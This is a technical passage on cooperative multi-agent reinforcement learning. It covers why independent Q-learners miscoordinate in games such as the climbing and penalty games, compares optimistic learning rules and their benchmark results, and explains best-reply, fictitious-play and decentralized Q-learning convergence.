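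Once learners reach an equilibrium, they tend to stay there. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) proves this for ε-greedy Q-learning when every agent has a single best action in every situation. If a disturbance moves the Q-values by less than half the smallest gap between a best and a second-best action, no agent's preferred action changes, so the agents behave as before and the Q-values return to where they were. In the climbing game with $\varepsilon=0.05$, that smallest gap is about 0.4 at (b, b) and about 10 at (a, a). The optimum, (a, a), can therefore withstand much larger disturbances than (b, b), but learners have difficulty reaching it.

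### Five causes of miscoordination

Matignon and colleagues name five causes of such failures, which can occur together. The main one in the climbing game is a "shadowed" equilibrium. An equilibrium is shadowed by another joint action if some agent deviating alone from the equilibrium can get a lower payoff than any agent would get by deviating alone from the other joint action. An agent that deviates alone from (a, a) or (b, b) can get −30, while one that deviates alone from (c, c) gets at least 0, so (c, c) shadows both equilibria. A related term, "relative overgeneralisation", refers to the learners' preference for actions that do well against a wide range of partner behaviour.

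Another cause is that a game can have several optimal joint actions, and the agents may aim for different ones. In the penalty game, if one agent aims for (a, a) and the other for (c, c), they incur the penalty, even though each agent's action is part of an optimal joint action. A central planner avoids this problem because it chooses both actions. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating a common-payoff game as a single-agent problem over joint actions preserves the optimal value but loses the information about which optimum each agent will pick.

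The other three causes are hard for an independent learner to tell apart: changes in its teammates' policies, its teammates' exploration, and random rewards. For example, in a partly random version of the climbing game, (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. An agent that sometimes gets 14 for b has to work out that the average is only 7 and that the zeros are not caused by its partner's mistakes.

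Exploration becomes a larger problem as the team grows. If each of $n$ agents explores with probability $e$, the probability that at least one of them does so in a given round is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

If each agent explores with probability $e=0.05$, the chance that at least one explores in a given round is 9.75 per cent for two agents, 40 per cent for ten and 92 per cent for fifty. A team of fifty would therefore observe the result of its intended joint policy in only about 8 per cent of rounds. To keep the chance of any exploration at 10 per cent, each of the fifty agents could explore in only about 0.2 per cent of rounds. Agents that respond too quickly to a teammate's exploration can also abandon a good policy, which then disturbs the other agents' policies.

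### Ignoring bad payoffs

Changing how agents summarise their payoffs can reveal a hidden optimum. *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* (Panait, Sullivan and Luke, 2013) pictures the joint payoffs as a landscape with a broad low hill and a narrow high one. The narrow hill disappears when an agent averages over its partner's random actions, but stands out when the agent keeps only the best of 20 payoffs for each action.

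Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller introduced distributed Q-learning, which never lowers a Q-value, in 2000. Its update is

$$Q_{\max}(x,a) \leftarrow \max\big\{\,Q_{\max}(x,a),\; r+\beta\max_v Q_{\max}(x',v)\,\big\}$$

The values start at the lowest possible payoff. In the climbing game, agent 1's values rise to 11, 7 and 5, so action a ranks first. The rule assumes that teammates will eventually choose the actions that produce these payoffs.

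In the penalty game, a and c both reach a maximum of 10, so the maximum alone doesn't determine which optimum to choose. Distributed Q-learning therefore adds a convention that an agent changes its policy only when its current action no longer has the highest value. Suppose the agents try (a, a) before (c, c). The value of a jumps to 10 for both agents in the same round, so both adopt a. When they later try (c, c), the value of c only ties with that of a, so neither agent changes its policy. Exploration can't undo this agreement, so the agents can keep exploring at a constant rate indefinitely.

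Lauer and Riedmiller's proof that the method finds an optimum covers only deterministic games. In the partly random climbing game, the method fails because a single lucky round at (b, b) sets the value of b to 14, above the 11 that (a, a) always gives, and that value never falls. One way to limit this error is to use the optimistic values only to decide what to explore, as *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does with neural networks.

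### Partial optimism

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, lets bad payoffs count for less instead of ignoring them. Let $\delta = r+\beta\max_v Q(x',v)-Q(x,a)$ be the difference between the new estimate and the old entry. The agent uses a larger step size for increases than for decreases:

$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow Q(x,a) + \begin{cases}\alpha_+\,\delta & \text{if } \delta\ge 0\\ \alpha_-\,\delta & \text{if } \delta<0\end{cases}\qquad 0<\alpha_-<\alpha_+$$

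With small learning rates, a Q-value settles where the average increase equals the average decrease. If $\alpha_+$ is ten times $\alpha_-$ and the partner plays at random, agent 1's values for actions a, b and c in the climbing game are 6.7, 4.8 and 4.2, and agent 2's are 6.7, 3.3 and 5.2. Action a, which plain Q-learning ranked last for agent 1, now ranks first for both agents.

The same asymmetry exaggerates random payoffs. When both agents play b in the partly random game, its value settles near

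$$14\,\frac{\alpha_+}{\alpha_++\alpha_-}\approx 12.7$$

which again exceeds 11. To bring this value below 11, $\alpha_-$ would have to be more than 27 per cent of $\alpha_+$. But a ranks first for both agents against a random partner only if $\alpha_-$ is less than about 15 per cent of $\alpha_+$. No ratio meets both conditions, so hysteretic learners can do well in this game only if they find (a, a) before they settle on (b, b). *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* accordingly credits the method with easing just one aspect of non-stationarity.

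Lenient learning starts out almost fully optimistic and becomes stricter. Panait and colleagues assign each action a temperature $T$, which starts at 500 and falls by half a per cent each time the agent uses the action. The agent always learns from a payoff at least as high as the action's current value. It learns from a lower payoff only with probability

$$0.01 + 2.5^{-2T}$$

This probability stays close to 1 per cent for the first thousand uses of an action and reaches one half after about 1,430 uses. The method assumes that early low payoffs come mostly from a partner's exploration and that persistent ones come from the game itself.

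Panait and colleagues show how this works in a fully random climbing game. Each joint action has two equally likely payoffs with the same average as before, so (a, a) pays 10 or 12, (a, b) pays 5 or −65, and (b, b) pays 14 or 0. Both agents first estimate the value of b at 14 and play it often. This lowers the temperature of b, so the agents stop ignoring its payoffs of 0. As their estimate for b falls towards 7, they try other actions. The temperature of a is still high, so the agents update its value only on its high payoffs, and both switch to a.

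Recursive frequency-maximum Q-learning (recursive FMQ) adjusts its optimism to the evidence. It builds on a heuristic by Spiros Kapetanakis and Daniel Kudenko. The agent keeps an ordinary average $Q(a)$, a maximum $Q_{\max}(a)$ and a running estimate $F(a)$ of how often the action earns that maximum. It then ranks its actions by

$$E(a) = [1-F(a)]\,Q(a) + F(a)\,Q_{\max}(a)$$

If both agents play a in the ordinary climbing game, $F(a)$ approaches 1 and $E(a)$ approaches 11. If both play b in the partly random game, b averages 7 and earns its maximum of 14 half the time, so its score is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 14 = 10.5, just below 11. The rule depends on the same maximum recurring, so if payoffs varied continuously, $F$ would stay near zero and the agent would again score actions by their average payoff. Matignon and colleagues designed recursive FMQ only for games with one state.

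Lauer and Riedmiller also devised a method that provably converges when payoffs are random. Each agent keeps a list of values for each of its actions, and all agents use the same list position for the same joint action, so they can tell joint actions apart without seeing one another's actions. But the lists grow with the number of joint actions, so the method loses the small tables that make independent learning attractive.

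### Optimism as a taste for risk

These rules began as heuristics. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, connect optimism to the theory of risk. In a game with one state, their approach amounts to replacing an action's average payoff by

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log E\big[e^{\kappa r}\big]$$

where a larger $\kappa$ gives good outcomes more weight. The formula tends to the average as $\kappa$ approaches zero and to the maximum as $\kappa$ grows. With $\kappa=0.2$ and a random partner, agent 1's values in the climbing game are 6.0, 4.5 and 2.3, and a ranks first for agent 2 as well.

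Zhang and colleagues prove that, for deterministic joint policies, the points where their gradient method can stop are exactly the ordinary equilibria. Optimism has no effect there because teammates' actions are not uncertain. The method can therefore still end at a bad equilibrium, though optimism makes this less likely. In a small grid world where the agents computed their values exactly, ordinary learners concentrated on a safe but inferior position, while optimistic learners concentrated on the optimum. The sample-based version of the method assumes deterministic transitions.

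*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves a similar result for large populations of agents playing coordination games. Sufficiently risk-seeking agents spend most of their time at the equilibrium with the highest payoff, while sufficiently risk-averse agents spend most of theirs at the one with the best worst-case payoff.

### The 500-trial comparison

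Matignon and colleagues tested five algorithms on the penalty and climbing games: plain Q-learning, three versions modified to improve coordination, and WoLF-PHC ("win or learn fast" policy hill climbing), a method for competitive games. WoLF-PHC shifts probability towards the action with the highest estimated value, in small steps while the agent does better than its own average policy and large steps while it does worse. The table gives the percentage of 500 trials in which the agents' preferred actions ended at the optimum. A dash marks a combination with no result.

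| Game | Plain | Distributed | Hysteretic | Recursive FMQ | WoLF-PHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, $k=0$ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Penalty, $k=-100$ | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Climbing | 16 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Climbing, partly random | – | 7 | 82 | 100 | – |
| Climbing, fully random | – | – | 0 | 58 | – |

In the ordinary climbing game, plain Q-learning succeeded in 16 per cent of trials, and all three optimistic methods succeeded in every trial. When the payoff for (b, b) was made random, distributed Q-learning failed, as expected, and hysteretic Q-learning succeeded in 82 per cent of trials. When every payoff was random, hysteretic Q-learning never succeeded. In that fully random game, with a ten-to-one ratio of step sizes and a partner acting at random, agent 1 values b at 8.3 and a at 7.0, so it ranks b first. Agent 2 ranks c first, so neither agent begins by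 favouring its part of the optimum.

Matignon and colleagues left out lenient learning because it was too hard to tune and because, they wrote, earlier tests had found it equivalent to Kapetanakis and Kudenko's original heuristic. Panait and colleagues' results support that equivalence only for the easier games. On the fully random climbing game, their lenient learners reached the optimum in 93.5 per cent of runs, and the heuristic in about 40 per cent. Their runs lasted 7,500 rounds, compared with at most 5,000 in Matignon and colleagues' study, and each team tuned its own settings. The two studies' percentages are therefore not directly comparable, but they do show that independent learners can usually solve even this version of the game.

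The algorithms' results differ more in larger teams. In a penalty game for two to five agents, plain Q-learning found an optimum in every trial when payoffs were deterministic. When the safe action b paid a random amount, its success rate was 100 per cent with two agents, 98 with three, 6 with four and 10 with five. Recursive FMQ stayed above 90 per cent throughout. Hysteretic Q-learning succeeded in 14 per cent of trials with four agents and 56 per cent with five.

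### The exploration schedule

The 97 per cent for plain Q-learning in the penalty game looks odd beside Claus and Boutilier's remark that a large penalty virtually guarantees the worse equilibrium. The result depends on careful tuning. Matignon and colleagues ran the game with $k=-100$ for 3,000 rounds, starting from a temperature of 5,000 and multiplying it by a constant factor after each round. They averaged over 1,000 trials:

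| Factor per round | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that reached an optimum | 0% | 61.7% | 84% | 96.6% | 73.4% |

With a decay factor of 0.9, the temperature falls to 10, the size of the best payoff, after about 60 rounds, and the agents commit too early. With a factor of 0.998, it is still about 12 when the trial stops, so the agents are still choosing almost at random. Starting temperatures of 500 and 100 both gave about 85 per cent with a factor of 0.995, so the speed of the decline mattered far more than the starting temperature.

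The main comparison on this game also used an unusually large step size, 0.9. With that setting, a Q-value mostly reflects the latest payoff rather than the long-run average that makes b look best. This may explain part of the success. A designer who didn't know the game would have no obvious way to find such settings. Distributed Q-learning and recursive FMQ avoid the problem because they work with a constant exploration rate.

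### Larger tasks

The same weaknesses appear in games with several states when agents are penalised for failing to coordinate on the optimum. Matignon and colleagues tested learners on a six-state game by Craig Boutilier, in which the agents can take a safe route with a reward of 7 or a better one that carries a penalty of 100 if they then choose incompatible actions. Plain Q-learners took the better route in 6 per cent of 200 trials, while distributed and hysteretic learners took it in all of them. When the safe route's reward was 14 or 0 at random, plain Q-learners took the better route in 12 per cent of trials, distributed learners in none and hysteretic learners in 39 per cent.

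Plain Q-learning looked better on bigger and noisier tasks. In one, 270 actuators on a simulated surface had to push an object to a goal. After 300 trials, plain Q-learners needed about 20 steps, where perfect control without noise would take three, and hysteretic learners did no better. Distributed Q-learners failed to coordinate. Matignon and colleagues explain that at most 16 actuators can affect the object at any moment, so a large team is not necessarily harder to coordinate. In a pursuit task for two predators, however, plain Q-learners made the fewest captures. They also received the fewest penalties, about 2,300 in 1,000 trials against 6,100 for distributed Q-learners, which suggests that they had mostly learned to be cautious rather than to cooperate.

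Zhang and colleagues' ball-balancing test, in which two agents tilt a table to keep a ball in the centre, also shows small differences. Over ten runs, the best optimistic learners scored 169.2 on average, hysteretic learners 167.9 and plain Q-learners 167.1. The 2.1-point gap between the best and the plain learners is about 1 per cent, and smaller than the plain learners' standard deviation of 4.1. The optimistic learners were more consistent, but they have little to gain on a task without a strongly shadowed optimum.

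### Joint tables, ties and crowding

Two recent studies address how independent learning compares with joint learning and how crowding affects learning, though neither uses a shared-cost game in the strict sense. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026), two predators chased two prey on a grid. Independent learners each received their own payoff, while the central learner kept one table of joint actions for each team and learned from the team's summed payoff. Central learning did worse for both predators and prey, significantly worse in 22 of 24 comparisons on a 5 by 5 grid and in all 24 on an 8 by 8 grid.

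Part of the explanation, which dates from 1998, is that the agents with the joint table chose their actions by averaging over the partner's possible actions, which discards most of the extra information. When both predators instead carried out the highest-ranked joint action in the table, capture time fell from 40.8 to 23.7 steps in one setting of the small grid, where the prey were faster and stamina was unlimited. The change did not help in any setting on the larger grid, because the team had usually never tried the highest-ranked joint action in its table.

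That finding casts doubt on tabular comparisons more widely. Values started at zero and most payoffs were negative, so untried actions ranked highest and tied. Even after 200,000 episodes on the larger grid, independent learners had never tried their top-ranked action in 51 to 82 per cent of visits to a state. When they broke ties by taking the first action in the list, as common code does, they caught prey faster than the central learners in five of six settings. When both methods broke ties at random, the central learners were faster in five of six. Atif and Atif recommend that researchers use the same tie rule for all methods and report how much of the table the agents have filled. The 2012 comparison started all methods from the same initial values within each benchmark but did not report coverage.

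Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, varied the size of a grid and the number of agents that had to reach one goal. The agents shared one neural network, so they were not fully independent. They succeeded together on small, sparsely filled grids and almost never on crowded ones. Between these extremes, coordination repeatedly formed and collapsed. Yamaguchi attributes the collapses to changes in teammates' policies, because the agents' prediction errors varied more there. Removing the label that distinguished the agents reduced this variation, and the pattern disappeared. But agents with identical policies still change those policies as they learn, so removing the label doesn't isolate teammates' changes as the cause.

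*The Coordination Gap* (2026) found that independent Q-learners with conflicting interests can even do worse than chance in games where they should take turns winning. In shared-payoff games, the updates described so far still have a problem, because all agents change their behaviour while their teammates are trying to measure it. In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) prove that agents converge to an equilibrium in weakly acyclic games, allowing for constant exploration, if they keep their policies fixed during long batches of experience and adjust them only between batches.

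## Best-reply learning with policies held fixed between updates

While all agents keep their policies fixed, each faces an ordinary Markov decision problem and, given enough time, can learn a best reply to the others' policies. They can still fail to coordinate if they all switch to their best replies at the same time.

In the two-by-two game, matching on action 1 costs 1, matching on action 2 costs −1 and differing costs 2. Suppose agent 1 plays action 1 and agent 2 plays action 2, written (1, 2). Agent 1's best reply is action 2, and agent 2's is action 1. If both switch, they land on (2, 1), which also costs 2. Each agent's best reply is now the action it just gave up, so both switch back. They repeat this cycle forever, and every step costs 2, the highest cost in the table.

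### Inertia

The agents could take turns, but they would have to agree on an order, and an independent learner may not know that the others exist. Arslan and Yüksel use inertia instead. An agent that is playing a best reply keeps its policy. Any other agent keeps its policy with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise switches to a best reply, chosen at random if there are several.

With $\lambda=1/2$, four outcomes are equally likely from (1, 2): both agents stay, both switch and reach (2, 1), only agent 1 switches and they reach (2, 2), or only agent 2 switches and they reach (1, 1). Each update therefore leads to an equilibrium with probability 1/2, so the agents need two updates on average. Half the time they end at the worse equilibrium, (1, 1). Raising the cost of that equilibrium would not change this, because a best reply depends only on which action has the lower cost, not on the size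 of the difference.

For two agents, the chance that exactly one switches is $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which is highest at $\lambda=0.5$. Larger teams may need more inertia. Suppose ten agents all want to switch, but the team gets closer to an equilibrium only if one particular agent switches alone. The chance of this is 1/1,024 if $\lambda=0.5$ and about 3.9 per cent if $\lambda=0.9$.

The process reaches an equilibrium with probability 1 in every weakly acyclic game, meaning a game where, from any deterministic joint policy, some sequence of best-reply switches by one agent at a time leads to an equilibrium. Let $L$ be the largest number of switches the agents may need. For some $p_{\min} > 0$, the agents reach an equilibrium within $L$ updates with probability at least $p_{\min}$ from any joint policy. The chance that they have not reached one after $nL$ updates is therefore at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$,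 which tends to zero as $n$ grows. Once they reach one, no agent switches again.

### Replying to the whole past

Agents can also avoid the cycle through fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1949. Each agent plays a best reply to the frequencies of the others' past actions. The agents must see one another's actions, so independent learners can't use it directly. But Arslan and Yüksel point out that when two independent Q-learners with softmax exploration repeatedly play a one-state game, their long-run behaviour closely resembles a noisy version of fictitious play.

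If the two agents start at (1, 2), fictitious play first takes them to (2, 1), as before. Each has now seen the other play action 2 half the time. Action 2 is the better reply whenever the other agent plays it more than a quarter of the time, so both play action 2 in the third round and in every round after that.

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1996 that in a one-shot game with shared payoffs, the action frequencies converge to an equilibrium. In outline, after $t$ rounds, the next round moves each agent's frequencies about $1/t$ of the way towards its latest best reply. This lowers the shared expected cost by about $1/t$ times the amount the agent could save by that reply. Because the agents move simultaneously, their combined moves add an error of order $1/t^2$. These errors have a finite sum over all rounds, while the sum of $1/t$ is infinite. If the possible savings stayed above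 some fixed positive amount, the expected cost would therefore fall without limit, which is impossible in a finite game.

The frequencies can converge even if the agents never coordinate. In Claus and Boutilier's game, both agents receive 10 if their actions match and 0 if they differ. Agents that start at (1, 2) move to (2, 1) and then have no reason to prefer either action. If agent 1 breaks such ties by choosing action 1 and agent 2 by choosing action 2, they return to (1, 2) and repeat the cycle. The frequencies approach one half for each action, a mixed equilibrium with an expected payoff of 5, but the agents receive 0 in every round.

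### A game that takes millions of rounds

Convergence can also be extremely slow. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) constructs a game in which two agents receive the same payoffs. The table shows the payoffs when each agent has six actions. Agent 1 picks the row, agent 2 picks the column, and empty cells are payoffs of 0.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
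|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | | | | | 3 |
| b | | 6 | | | 7 | |
| c | | | 10 | 11 | | |
| d | | | 9 | | 8 | |
| e | | 5 | | | | 4 |
| f | 1 | | | | | |

The only deterministic equilibrium is the cell with payoff 11, which is also the optimum. The agents start in the bottom left corner, where the payoff is 1. From there the positive payoffs form a spiral. Agent 1 can move up to the 2, agent 2 can move right to the 3, agent 1 can move down to the 4, and so on to the 11 in the middle.

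In fictitious play, an agent changes its action only when another action would have earned at least as much in total over all past rounds. At the cell that pays $k$, the agent that has to move next gains only 1 more per round from the new action than from the old one. But the old action has a head start of $k-1$ for every round that the other agent spent on its previous action. If $N_k$ is the number of rounds the agents spend at the cell that pays $k$, then

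$$N_k=(k-1)\,(N_{k-1}+N_{k-2})$$

provided that agents switch as soon as two actions tie. The first few values are 1, 1, 4, 15, 76 and 455, and $N_{10}$ is about 2.3 million. The agents therefore first play the optimum after more than 2.5 million rounds. With eight actions each, they would need about 59 billion. For an even number $n$ of actions, Panageas and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed to get close to the equilibrium grows at least like $4^n\big((n/2-2)!\big)^4$, whatever rule the agents use to settle ties.

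The construction relies on the agents starting in the corner and weighting all past rounds equally, and on payoffs rising by only 1 at each step. If the agents instead start at a random cell, they start in the corner with probability $1/n^2$. This multiplies the bound on the expected number of rounds by $1/n^2$, but the bound still grows faster than exponentially.

The spiral is short without the equal weighting. If the agents reply only to each other's current actions, at each cell exactly one of them can lower the cost by switching, and ten switches lead to the optimum. With an inertia of 1/2, this takes 20 updates on average. Even if the agents needed 1,000 rounds to learn each best reply, they would reach the optimum after about 20,000 rounds.

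### Decentralized Q-learning

Arslan and Yüksel's decentralized Q-learning follows the best-reply process with inertia, but the agents learn their best replies from experience. The agents divide time into exploration phases, during which each keeps one deterministic policy, its baseline. Each agent does the following:

1. At every step of the phase, it takes its baseline action with probability $1-\rho$ and a random action with probability $\rho$.
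2. It updates its Q-table by ordinary Q-learning. The step size for each entry shrinks with the number of times the agent has updated that entry in the current phase.
3. At the end of the phase, it lists all deterministic policies that pick, in every state, an action whose Q-value is within a tolerance $\delta$ of the lowest.
4. If its baseline is on this list, it keeps it. Otherwise it keeps it with probability $\lambda$ and switches to a random policy from the list with probability $1-\lambda$.
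5. It resets its Q-table to values within a fixed range and starts the next phase.

Arslan and Yüksel prove that the baselines reach an equilibrium in every weakly acyclic game, and so in every shared-cost game, under four conditions:

- **Reachable states.** From any state, some finite sequence of joint actions leads to any other state with positive probability. Agents that keep exploring then visit every state and try every action again and again.
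- **Small tolerance.** The tolerance $\delta$ is positive but smaller than $\bar\delta$, the smallest non-zero difference between two of an agent's Q-values in the same state, over all agents, states and deterministic policies of the others.
- **Little exploration.** The probability $\rho$ is positive, but so small that the others' random actions shift an agent's Q-values by less than half of $\delta$ and less than half of $\bar\delta-\delta$.
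- **Long phases.** For any $\epsilon>0$ there is a phase length beyond which the baselines form an equilibrium with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ in every sufficiently late phase.

If the phases grow without limit, this probability tends to one. If they grow fast enough, the baselines settle on one equilibrium with probability one.

In the two-by-two game, suppose the agents care only about the current round. Against action 1, an agent's two Q-values differ by 1, and against action 2 they differ by 3, so $\bar\delta=1$. With $\delta=1/2$, exploration must shift the Q-values by less than 1/4. A teammate that explores with probability $\rho$ plays the wrong action with probability $\rho/2$, which shifts the Q-value of action 2 by $3\rho/2$. The condition therefore holds if $\rho$ is below 1/6.

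### Why the agents reach an equilibrium

The tolerance separates equally good actions from worse ones. Suppose that at the end of a phase, every estimated Q-value is off by less than half the smaller of $\delta$ and $\bar\delta-\delta$. If two actions are equally good, their estimates differ by less than $\delta$, so both stay on the list. If one action is worse, its true Q-value is higher by at least $\bar\delta$, so its estimate is higher by more than $\delta$ and the agent excludes it. The list then contains exactly the agent's best replies, and the update is a step of the best-reply process with inertia. With a tolerance of zero, noise could keep an agent switching between two equally good policies.

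Mistakes still happen occasionally, because a phase is finite. Let $\eta$ be the probability that some agent's estimates are too far off in at least one of $L$ consecutive phases. If the agents are at an equilibrium, they leave it during those phases with probability at most $\eta$. If they aren't, they reach one with probability at least $(1-\eta)\,p_{\min}$. In the long run, the probability that they are at an equilibrium is therefore at least about

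$$\frac{(1-\eta)\,p_{\min}}{\eta+(1-\eta)\,p_{\min}}$$

In the two-by-two game with an inertia of 1/2, $p_{\min}$ is 1/2, so an error probability of 1 per cent guarantees 98 per cent. If $p_{\min}$ were 1/1,024, the same error probability would guarantee only 9 per cent. Large teams with long paths to equilibrium therefore need much more accurate estimates.

The theorem applies to any equilibrium, good or bad. In the two-by-two game, agents that start miscoordinated still end at the worse equilibrium about half the time. Yongacoglu and colleagues' 2019 variant adds a memory of past performance to reach the team optimum.

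### How long a phase has to be

Arslan and Yüksel tested the method on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is weakly acyclic for the parameters they chose, though it is not a shared-cost game. Two agents each cooperate or defect. Each receives 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 2 and the other receives −1. A state variable records, with 70 per cent reliability, whether both cooperated in the previous step. In one equilibrium both agents always defect, and in the other each cooperates exactly when the state indicates that both cooperated.

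The agents explored with probability 0.1 and had an inertia of 0.5. The table gives the share of 1,000 policy updates at which the baselines formed an equilibrium, averaged over all 16 starting points.

| Steps per phase | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At an equilibrium | 26% | 53% | 78% | 93% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

A hundred steps per phase were enough for most purposes in this game, where each agent has only four Q-values to learn. The test used a tolerance of zero and did not reset the Q-tables, so it falls outside the theorem's conditions. An exact best-reply process ran in parallel for comparison. With 1,000 steps per phase, the learners were almost always at an equilibrium, but their joint policy matched that of the exact process only 69 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 97 per cent only with 50,000 steps per phase.

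Designers have no formula for the phase length in a new game. It depends on $\bar\delta$, $p_{\min}$ and how often the agents visit each state, and an independent learner knows none of these. Rare exploration makes phases long. With $\rho=0.1$ and two actions, an agent tries its non-baseline action on average once in 20 visits to a state. With ten equally common states, it needs about 20,000 steps to try that action 100 times in each. In a larger team, each agent has to explore less because the others' random actions add up, so phases have to be even longer.

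If the phases grow without limit, the agents do not need to know a sufficient phase length in advance, but they update their policies less and less often. They still have to choose a tolerance and an exploration probability below thresholds that depend on the game.

A second algorithm by Arslan and Yüksel avoids computing best replies. In each phase, every agent picks one random alternative policy and keeps two Q-tables, one for its baseline policy and one for the alternative. The agent may switch to the alternative if it is no worse in any state, within the tolerance, and clearly better in at least one. This version converges in a strictly larger class of games. But the search can be slow, because an agent with two actions in each of ten states has 1,024 deterministic policies and tests only one alternative per phase.

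### Phases that do not line up

Decentralized Q-learning also requires all agents to start and end their phases together. This takes some coordination, although the agents are otherwise unaware of one another. If agent 2 changes its policy during agent 1's phase, agent 1's table mixes data from two different decision problems.

*Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) lets each agent choose its own phase lengths, as long as they all lie between $T$ and $RT$ steps for some fixed ratio $R$. The main change is a constant step size. Suppose that in the two-by-two game agent 1 has tried each action 1,000 times while agent 2 played action 1, and agent 2 then switches to action 2. With step sizes of $1/n$, each Q-value is the average of all past costs, and agent 1 needs another 334 trials of each action before action 2 looks better. With a constant step size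 of 0.01, it needs only 29 more of each.

Yongacoglu and colleagues divide time into active periods, in which every agent has between one and $R+1$ chances to change its policy, and quiet periods of at least $T/N$ steps, in which none of the $N$ agents can do so. Inertia now also makes it possible that nobody changes policy during an active period, so that everyone's estimates can catch up. If all agents have the same inertia $\lambda$, the probability of this is at least $\lambda^{N(R+1)}$. For ten agents and $R=2$, this bound is about 4 per cent with $\lambda=0.9$ but only about one in a billion with $\lambda=0.5$.

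They prove that in weakly acyclic games the baselines form an equilibrium with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ at every sufficiently late time, if the step sizes are small enough and $T$ is large enough given those step sizes and $R$. This is weaker than the best result for synchronised phases, where the baselines can settle with probability one. A constant step size never averages out all the noise, so occasional mistakes continue. Smaller steps reduce the noise, but the agents take longer to forget old data and need longer phases.

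Both algorithms require every agent to see the whole state. An agent that sees only part of it may face different costs and teammate behaviour each time it makes the same observation, even if no agent changes policy. Its observations then no longer follow a Markov decision problem, so the guarantee for Q-learning does not apply. Work on partially observable Markov potential games relaxes this requirement, but only for games in which each agent has a local state that the others' actions do not affect.

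### Satisficing paths

In the best-reply process, an agent that is not playing a best reply can switch only to a best reply, and in some games this restriction traps the agents in a cycle. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021) remove the restriction in *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*. An agent that is playing a best reply must still keep its policy, but any other agent may switch to any policy, including a randomised one. A sequence of joint policies that obeys this rule is called a satisficing path.

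In the earlier game, where agent 1 has cost 1 when the actions match and agent 2 has cost 1 when they differ, best replies cycle, but a satisficing path can reach the equilibrium in two steps. At (1, 1), only agent 1 is dissatisfied. It switches to playing action 1 with probability 0.4, although always playing action 2 would be better. Agent 2's best reply is now action 2, so both agents are dissatisfied and may switch to any policy. In the next step, both can switch to playing each action with probability 0.5, which is the equilibrium.

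The general proof uses the same detour. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) shows that in every finite one-shot game with $n$ agents, a satisficing path of at most $n$ steps leads from any starting point to an equilibrium. At each step, the dissatisfied agents change their policies so that they stay dissatisfied and at least one more agent becomes dissatisfied. If this continues until nobody is satisfied, all agents can switch to an equilibrium in one step. If it stops earlier, the satisfied agents keep their policies and the others move to an equilibrium among themselves. The hard part of the proof is showing that the agents who kept their policies are still satisfied afterwards.

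This shows that a path exists, but the agents have no practical way to compute it, since the last step can require finding an equilibrium. They can only search at random. The 2021 algorithm does this in exploration phases, during which each dissatisfied agent searches a finite grid of randomised policies. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches an approximate equilibrium with high probability in symmetric stochastic games, in which the agents are interchangeable. The search can be very slow. If two agents each pick at random from 1,024 policies, they hit a particular pair about once in a million attempts.

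The 2024 result requires randomised policies. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) gives a three-player game with a single deterministic equilibrium. If exactly two players are satisfied at the start, no deterministic satisficing path reaches that equilibrium, because whenever the third player becomes satisfied, one of the others becomes dissatisfied. The paper left open whether satisficing paths to equilibrium always exist in stochastic games with three or more agents and no special structure.

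Shared-cost games have satisficing paths anyway, because agents that switch to best replies one at a time follow one. In these games, the weaker rule mainly removes the need for agents to choose a best reply, though they must still recognise one. It doesn't help them find the optimum. In the two-by-two game, both agents are satisfied at the worse equilibrium, (1, 1), so every satisficing path that reaches it stays there.

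### Two critics instead of phases

Agents can also separate learning from policy changes without phases, by updating everything at every step but at different speeds. Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, give each agent three sets of numbers. The "actor" is its randomised policy $\pi$. A fast "critic" estimates the value $q(x,u)$ of each of the agent's own actions in each state, and a slow critic estimates the value $v(x)$ of each state. In payoffs, after taking action $u$ in state $x$, receiving $r$ and arriving in $x'$, the agent updates

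$$q(x,u) \leftarrow q(x,u) + a_k\,\frac{r+\beta v(x')-q(x,u)}{\pi(u\mid x)}$$

It also updates the actor and the slow critic in every state $y$:

$$\pi(y) \leftarrow \pi(y) + b_k\,\big[\mathrm{br}(y)-\pi(y)\big]$$

$$v(y) \leftarrow v(y) + c_k\,\Big[\sum_{w}\pi(w\mid y)\,q(y,w)-v(y)\Big]$$

Here $\mathrm{br}(y)$ is the policy that takes the action with the highest $q$-value, except that it picks an action at random with probability $\rho$. Dividing by $\pi(u\mid x)$ compensates for the agent taking some actions less often than others. If the agent takes an action 1 per cent of the time, each update to that action's estimate is multiplied by a hundred, so all the agent's estimates in a state move at the same average rate.

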